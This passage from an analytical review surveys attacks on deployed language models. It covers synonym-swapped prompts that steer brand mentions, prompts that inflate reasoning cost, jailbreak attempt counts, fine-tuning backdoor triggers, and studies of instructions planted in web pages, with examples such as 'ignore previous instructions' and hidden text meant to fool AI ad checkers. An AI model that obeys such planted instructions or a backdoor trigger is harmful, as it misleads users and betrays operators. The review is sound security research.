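An attacker can also influence answers by supplying the prompt. Many websites offer ready-made prompts, and chatbots suggest them too. In *LLM Whisperer*, Lin, Gerchanovsky and colleagues (2024) replaced a few words in such prompts with synonyms to make a model mention a chosen brand, country or politician more often. In one prompt asking for a games console, changing "ultimate" to "superior" and "diverse" to "dissimilar" made one version of Llama 3 mention Xbox 55.9 percentage points more often in long answers.

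Lujo Bauer, one of the researchers, presented the work at the second Dagstuhl seminar. The report by Günnemann and colleagues gives the main result as an increase of up to 78%, which is the largest gain, in percentage points, among thousands of combinations of prompt, target and model. For brands that the model already mentioned occasionally, the average gain was between 0.43 and 2.05 points, depending on the model. All six models were small and open, with at most 8 billion parameters, and the method picked synonyms using word probabilities that many commercial services don't reveal.

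Small average gains could still be useful to an advertiser who can test many prompts and publish only the best. Lin and colleagues similarly chose six pairs of prompts with large effects for a study with 845 participants. Among people shown an answer about televisions, 25% picked the target brand after the original prompt and 57% after the altered one. The increase was statistically significant for four of the six products, and there was almost none for laptops. Participants generally rated the altered prompts as no less clear and no more biased than the originals.

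Debar and colleagues wrote that no one had demonstrated complete control of a model's output. These experiments come close for a single feature of an answer, such as its language. Lin and colleagues found two rewordings of a question about pressure cookers that took one model from never naming a certain brand to always naming it. But making a model name a brand takes much less control than dictating what it says about the brand, and none of these attackers could make a model give whatever answer they wanted to any question.

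### Making a model slow or expensive

The Dagstuhl group imagined an input that makes the model itself fail. Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, have made a version of this practical. An answer takes more computing when these steps are longer, and the wording of a question can greatly lengthen them.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ReasoningBomb*, trained a model to write short questions that provoke very long reasoning. They tested the questions on ten models, including GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, using only the access a customer has. The reasoning models produced an average of 19,263 reasoning tokens per question, and the attack drew six to seven times as many tokens as ordinary questions. The questions read naturally, and a check of both question and answer flagged only 1.6% of the attacks.

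An attacker who pays by the token would mostly run up their own bill, but with a free trial or a fixed monthly fee, the provider bears the cost. An earlier method that Liu and colleagues describe places demanding decoy problems in material that the model retrieves, so that another person's question triggers the extra work.

Slow answers to an attacker do not by themselves deny anyone else the service. To estimate the effect on other users, Liu and colleagues simulated a server on which malicious requests made up 10% of the traffic. These requests consumed 64.3% of the computing time and roughly halved the number of ordinary requests the server could handle. If each malicious request took *m* times as much computing as an ordinary one, their share would be 0.1*m* / (0.1*m* + 0.9). With *m* = 7 this is about 44%, and a share of 64.3% requires *m* to be about 16. The simulated damage is thus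 greater than the average difference in tokens would suggest, and probably depends on how short the ordinary requests were. Sending a tenth of all traffic to one of the largest chatbots would take an enormous number of accounts, so a small company's assistant is an easier target.

According to Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses*, most studies measure only the extra work an attack causes the model, not whether the service fails. Failure depends on how much spare capacity the service has, whether delayed requests pile up and what happens when an answer is late, so the same slowdown may be harmless in one system and disastrous in another. Providers can limit the work a request may cause, but the limit has to apply before the stage that uses the most computation. For example, a cap on the length of the visible answer would not limit the reasoning that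 precedes it.

### Getting round restrictions

The book experiment also shows how much effort a jailbreak can take. For the Harry Potter novel, Ahmed and colleagues needed 258 automated attempts to get Claude 3.7 Sonnet to begin reproducing the text and 5,179 for GPT-4.1. Across the books, GPT-4.1 often took 10 to 1,000 times as many attempts as Claude. Even so, they describe a budget of 10,000 attempts as cheap, so the extra attempts would cost a patient attacker little. Thousands of similar requests might attract the provider's attention, though. GPT-4.1 also began refusing again at the end of the first chapter, so even after a successful jailbreak the attacker would have had only 4% of the book.

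Someone who can tamper with fine-tuning data may not need repeated attempts. In another experiment, Souly and colleagues planted a trigger that made Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-3.5 Turbo comply with harmful requests they would otherwise refuse. Again the number of poisoned examples mattered most, even when the researchers increased the clean data for the Llama model from 1,000 examples to 100,000. The result is misuse enablement, but the attack requires much more access than a jailbreak. Most of the jailbreaks reviewed in *SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) work through an ordinary chat window or programming interface.

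Researchers usually measure a jailbreak by its success rate, the percentage of forbidden requests that the model answers. Xu and colleagues compared 13 attacks and 5 defences on several measures and found that the success rate often conflicted with the others. For example, an attack with a high success rate may fail when repeated, or work on one model but not another.

The success rate also depends on what counts as success. Ahmed and colleagues could compare each answer with the printed book. Researchers usually have no such reference text for dangerous instructions, so they often use another language model to judge whether the answer fulfils the request. This method can detect that the model stopped refusing, but it may not establish whether the instructions would work, which is what matters to someone planning to use them.

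## What attacks on deployed systems show about attackers' aims

Experiments can show that an attack is possible, but researchers have to study deployed systems to learn which attacks people attempt. The easiest attempts to find are instructions planted in web pages for language models to read. Anyone can collect such pages, and the wording often shows what the writer wanted a model to do. Three teams published studies of these pages in March and April 2026.

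### Instructions planted in web pages

For *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026), Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues searched Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, for 3,963 phrases such as "ignore previous instructions". The search covered 1.2 billion web addresses from October 2025. They added results from Censys and Shodan, two services that scan the internet for servers. Many matches came from tutorials and articles about prompt injection, so they reviewed the matches and confirmed 15,387 of 31,206 as real injections, on 2,042 hosts (roughly, websites). In Common Crawl alone, about eight addresses in a million contained an injection.

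To judge intent, the researchers grouped the injections by meaning, and two of them read each group and assigned it one or more aims. They derived the categories from the injections instead of using an existing taxonomy. The shares below add up to more than 100% because an injection can have several aims.

| Aim | Typical instruction | Injections | Share | Hosts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disrupting the system | Output random numbers or endless text | 8,894 | 57.8% | 1,864 |
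| Protecting data | Do not train on this page or reuse personal details | 4,093 | 26.6% | 1,795 |
| Detecting AI bots | If you are an AI, include a certain word in your reply | 3,096 | 20.1% | 245 |
| Unclear override | Ignore earlier instructions and do something else | 2,632 | 17.1% | 121 |
| Manipulating reputation | Praise this product or cite this page | 1,521 | 9.9% | 139 |
| Stealing data | Reveal your system prompt or secrets | 13 | 0.1% | 10 |

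A few websites contribute heavily to these totals. One site has 540 pages with instructions for models to treat it as the authoritative source on its subject, and these account for more than a third of the reputation manipulation. Counting hosts instead would also skew the results, because a single template that tells the model to repeat a fixed phrase indefinitely appears on 1,018 hosts, about half the total, almost always once per host. Many of these sites probably share software or an operator, or copied the line from one another.

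In most cases the "attacker" is the website's owner, since about 78% of the injections were in material from the site's operator. The main targets were programs that collect web pages automatically. Khodayari and colleagues class disruption as offensive and data protection as defensive, but at least 1,617 of the 2,042 hosts must have had both, because the two host counts add up to far more than the total. Many owners who tell a model to output random numbers may therefore be trying to spoil the data of someone copying their site. The Dagstuhl list has no category for this aim, because it describes people who attack a model only as adversaries, not as people who might be defending something of their own.

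Google reported a scan of the same archive in *AI threats in the wild* (2026), using several of its monthly versions, each with two to three billion pages. Its researchers searched for common injection phrases, had Gemini classify the intent of each suspicious passage and judge whether it belonged in the document, and then checked the results by hand. Most of what they found fell into a few groups:

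- harmless pranks, such as making an assistant change its tone
- guidance for AI summaries, such as asking a model to add context for readers
- search promotion, which asks assistants to recommend a business over its rivals
- attempts to deter AI agents, including a link to a page that never finishes loading
- malicious instructions to steal data or delete a user's files

Google did not publish the share of each group, but it reported that detections in the malicious category rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. This increase is hard to interpret without the underlying counts, since a rise from 25 cases to 33 would also be 32%. Google found little sophistication even in this category. One attempt at data theft was plainly a website author's experiment, and the commands to delete files seemed unlikely to work.

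*Fooling AI Agents*, by Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, drew on data the company's systems collected while looking for threats. The researchers classified each injection by what its author seemed to want and graded it by the harm it would do if it succeeded. The most common intents were irrelevant output (28.6%), data destruction (14.2%) and getting past AI content moderation (9.5%).

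The moderation category includes the study's clearest example of a criminal aim. In December 2025 Unit 42 reported a page that advertised military glasses with a fake discount and invented customer comments. The page contained 24 hidden attempts to persuade an AI ad checker to approve it. The attacker's objective was a false verdict, and the motive was presumably to sell the glasses. Attackers used other pages to try to make an agent donate money, buy running shoes or subscribe to a paid service.

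### Why the studies disagree

Different samples and categories explain some of the disagreement. A security company's telemetry is likely to include more scams than a general archive, and neither of the other studies has a category for getting past moderation. Two of the studies evidently drew on rather different collections of pages. Unit 42 classed 37.8% of delivery methods as visible plain text, whereas Khodayari and colleagues could confirm only 236 of their 15,387 injections as visible, although some pages had changed before they checked.

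Google and Khodayari and colleagues both used Common Crawl, so sampling is a weaker explanation for the differences between their findings. They may have searched different parts of it. About half of the injections in the larger dataset were in HTTP headers, which a server sends before the page and a browser does not display, while Google describes searching the pages themselves. Their categories also differ, since Google has none for disruption and Khodayari and colleagues have none for pranks. Google could therefore class an instruction to tell a story about a unicorn as a prank, while Khodayari and colleagues could class it as disruption or an unclear override.

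How destructive commands are classified depends heavily on who classifies them. Khodayari and colleagues found 157 injections with such commands, about 1% of the total, and classified them as disruption. Google called such commands malicious but thought that most of the people who wrote them were experimenting or playing pranks. Unit 42 placed them in its most severe category because it graded potential harm, not the likelihood that a command would work. Its cases include a page comment telling an agent to send $5,000 to a PayPal account. The writer may have been a thief hoping to find a careless agent or someone making a joke, and the text does not show which.

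Data theft was rare in both scans of Common Crawl, but this is only weak evidence that attackers don't want data, because a public page is a poor way to reach a particular company's files. The email with a hidden instruction described earlier would work much better, and it would never appear in a web archive. Similarly, Khodayari and colleagues found only 48 injections that promoted a job candidate, but applicants usually send their CVs straight to employers.

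Searching for known phrases also finds crude attacks more easily than sophisticated ones. Khodayari and colleagues call their count a lower bound because their method would miss disguised instructions, most instructions in other languages, and pages that show an injection only to AI agents. A skilled attacker has good reason to use all of these techniques, so the low sophistication that Google observed may partly reflect the limits of its search.

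### Whether the planted instructions work

Khodayari and colleagues tested 100 of the injections on 13 models, giving each model the page in four formats and asking for a summary. The models followed the planted instruction in 81 of 5,200 runs, or 1.6%. Small models given plain text followed it most often, in 8% of runs, while commercial closed models followed it in five of 800 runs. When models received the page's code as well as its text, the input included signs that someone had hidden the instruction, but some models failed because the input was too long.

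These rates are low, but a planted line costs almost nothing and can stay in place for years. Among pages with an older copy in the Internet Archive, 66% already contained an injection a year earlier. Injections may persist even if they don't work, because an owner has little reason to remove a useless line that costs nothing to keep. The test covered only summaries, and an agent that can spend money or delete files might behave differently.

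Successful attacks are harder to observe than attempts. A seller whose advertisement gets past an AI check has no reason to explain how, and the company running the check may never find out. Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case in which such an injection had fooled a working ad-checking system. Its report describes the attacks as actively weaponised and directs readers to Palo Alto Networks' products. The company gains if readers take the threat seriously, which is a reason to give more weight to the pages the report reproduces than to its descriptions of them.

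### Recorded incidents and expert opinion

OWASP used records of real incidents to help rank the risks in its 2026 list. According to ReversingLabs, a software security company, the project collected records of 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms. It sorted them with automated classifiers, though only 6,639 had enough detail to be sorted. The incidents counted for a quarter of each final ranking and a vote by practitioners for three-quarters, because the project's leaders didn't want one noisy year of data to overrule the voters' judgement.

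Practitioners ranked prompt injection first, but it would not have made the top ten on recorded incidents alone. OWASP's report attributes this to good defence: "Teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database" (quoted in Infosecurity Magazine). If this is right, the incident record understates the danger.

Defences could plausibly explain the low count of incidents, because a blocked attack rarely produces a public report. But the count would also be low if practitioners overrated the risk, so the count alone doesn't show which explanation is right. Companies also work hard to protect confidential data, yet sensitive information disclosure ranked high in both the vote and the incidents, so effort alone doesn't keep a risk out of the record. Steve Wilson of OWASP told ReversingLabs that attackers are improving their injections faster than models are learning to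 detect them. That fits poorly with the defence explanation, unless the protection comes mainly from the surrounding system, such as limits on what an agent may do.

The web studies suggest another possibility, that attempts are common but mostly feeble. Thousands of pages carry injections, but few of the injections work, and many would do no harm if they did. Classification may also matter, because when an attacker uses prompt injection to obtain a file, a database may record the result as a disclosure without mentioning the technique.

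Comparing similar companies with strong and weak defences would be a better test. If OWASP is right, the poorly defended ones should suffer many more successful injections. Records of blocked attempts would also help if they separated serious attacks from pranks. Until someone publishes such figures, the vote is best read as a judgement about what could happen. Experts can reasonably rank a rare event first if it would be very damaging. However, many contributors to the list work for companies that sell protection. Wilson is an executive at the security company Exabeam, and Palo Alto Networks also contributes.

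Incident counts are an even poorer guide to attackers' aims, because the same category may include both accidents and attacks. Misinformation, for example, ranked low in the vote but near the top of the incident record, and it may cover both a coding assistant's confident mistake and a lie planted by a competitor.

### Copying models and stealing access

Evidence about people who use a model through ordinary accounts comes mainly from the companies that run the models and can examine their own traffic. Web pages and vulnerability databases contain little information about these people.

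In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, Anthropic (2026) accused three Chinese AI developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of copying Claude's abilities. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, so many accounts may have looked like busy customers when viewed separately. Anthropic inferred the purpose from coordination between accounts and from repetitive prompts aimed at valuable skills such as coding and reasoning. It also reported that MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to a new Claude model within a day of Anthropic releasing it.

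*GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (Google Threat Intelligence Group, 2026) describes a campaign in which attackers used more than 100,000 prompts to try to make Gemini reveal its full reasoning. The range of questions suggested that they wanted to reproduce its reasoning ability in other languages. Google attributed attempts to copy its models mainly to private companies and researchers rather than to state hackers.

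These reports are the best evidence that someone is pursuing the first Dagstuhl objective, stealing the model, and their scale makes casual curiosity unlikely. They also support the earlier distinction between a model's parameters and its abilities, since the alleged copiers collected answers and did not need the parameters. But Anthropic competes with the companies it accused, and it used the episode to argue for export controls that would restrict them. Outsiders cannot inspect its logs, and they can't tell from the number of exchanges how much the answers improved the other companies' models or how many exchanges served some purpose besides training.

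Other attackers want to use a model without paying for it. In a case made public in January 2025, Microsoft accused a group of using stolen customer credentials to enter its AI services and reselling the access, along with instructions for producing forbidden images. Thieves in such a scheme take computing time, not a copy of the model, and the account's owner may receive the bill. The owner's loss resembles that in a denial-of-wallet attack, but it is a side effect of the theft, and a thief would probably prefer a bill small enough to go unnoticed.

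Attackers also sell stolen access to other attackers. CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026) reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned on 24 November of "a marked rise" since September in cyberattacks by people using AI agents. Some attackers ran automated tools on cheap open models, while others used illicitly resold access to commercial ones. The buyer of resold access gets a capable model, while the seller's victim remains the registered customer.

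### Misuse and curiosity

The attackers in the British warning use the model as a tool against someone else's network. Claw Times describes a similar case from OWASP's review of incidents in early 2026, in which attackers used Claude and related tools to automate reconnaissance and exploit development against Mexican government agencies. The British agency found that the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent, but not novel, and said that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of those it had seen. Debar and colleagues used similar reasoning when they left such uses off their list.

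Misuse of this kind is good evidence of what people want from a model's output, but it does not always involve misuse enablement in NIST's sense. Someone who runs an open model without restrictions has no safeguards to bypass. An attacker using a commercial model may need a jailbreak, or may be able to split the work into requests that look like ordinary programming. We therefore cannot infer how many people jailbroke a model from the number of AI-assisted cyberattacks.

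Inferring harmful intent from a jailbreak is no safer. In a survey of UK adults that Kathrin Grosse and Ebert published in 2025, a quarter of regular users said they had tried jailbreaking a chatbot, often out of play or curiosity. The figure reported from the second Dagstuhl seminar is a third, but in the survey "up to a third" refers to other behaviour that may enable attacks. People planning a crime may not admit it to a survey, so the answers probably understate malice. If a quarter of regular users have tried jailbreaking, the malicious ones could be numerous even as a tiny fraction of the total.

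Counting attempts makes attackers' aims even harder to infer. In the book experiment, a single jailbreak of GPT-4.1 took thousands of automated attempts. In a provider's logs, a similar number could come from one persistent person or from thousands of people who each tried a trick they had seen online. To tell these cases apart, the provider would have to connect attempts by the same person and look at what that person requested after getting past the restrictions. A user who asks for a rude poem and then leaves has shown a different aim from one who spends the next hour asking how to get into a particular company's network.
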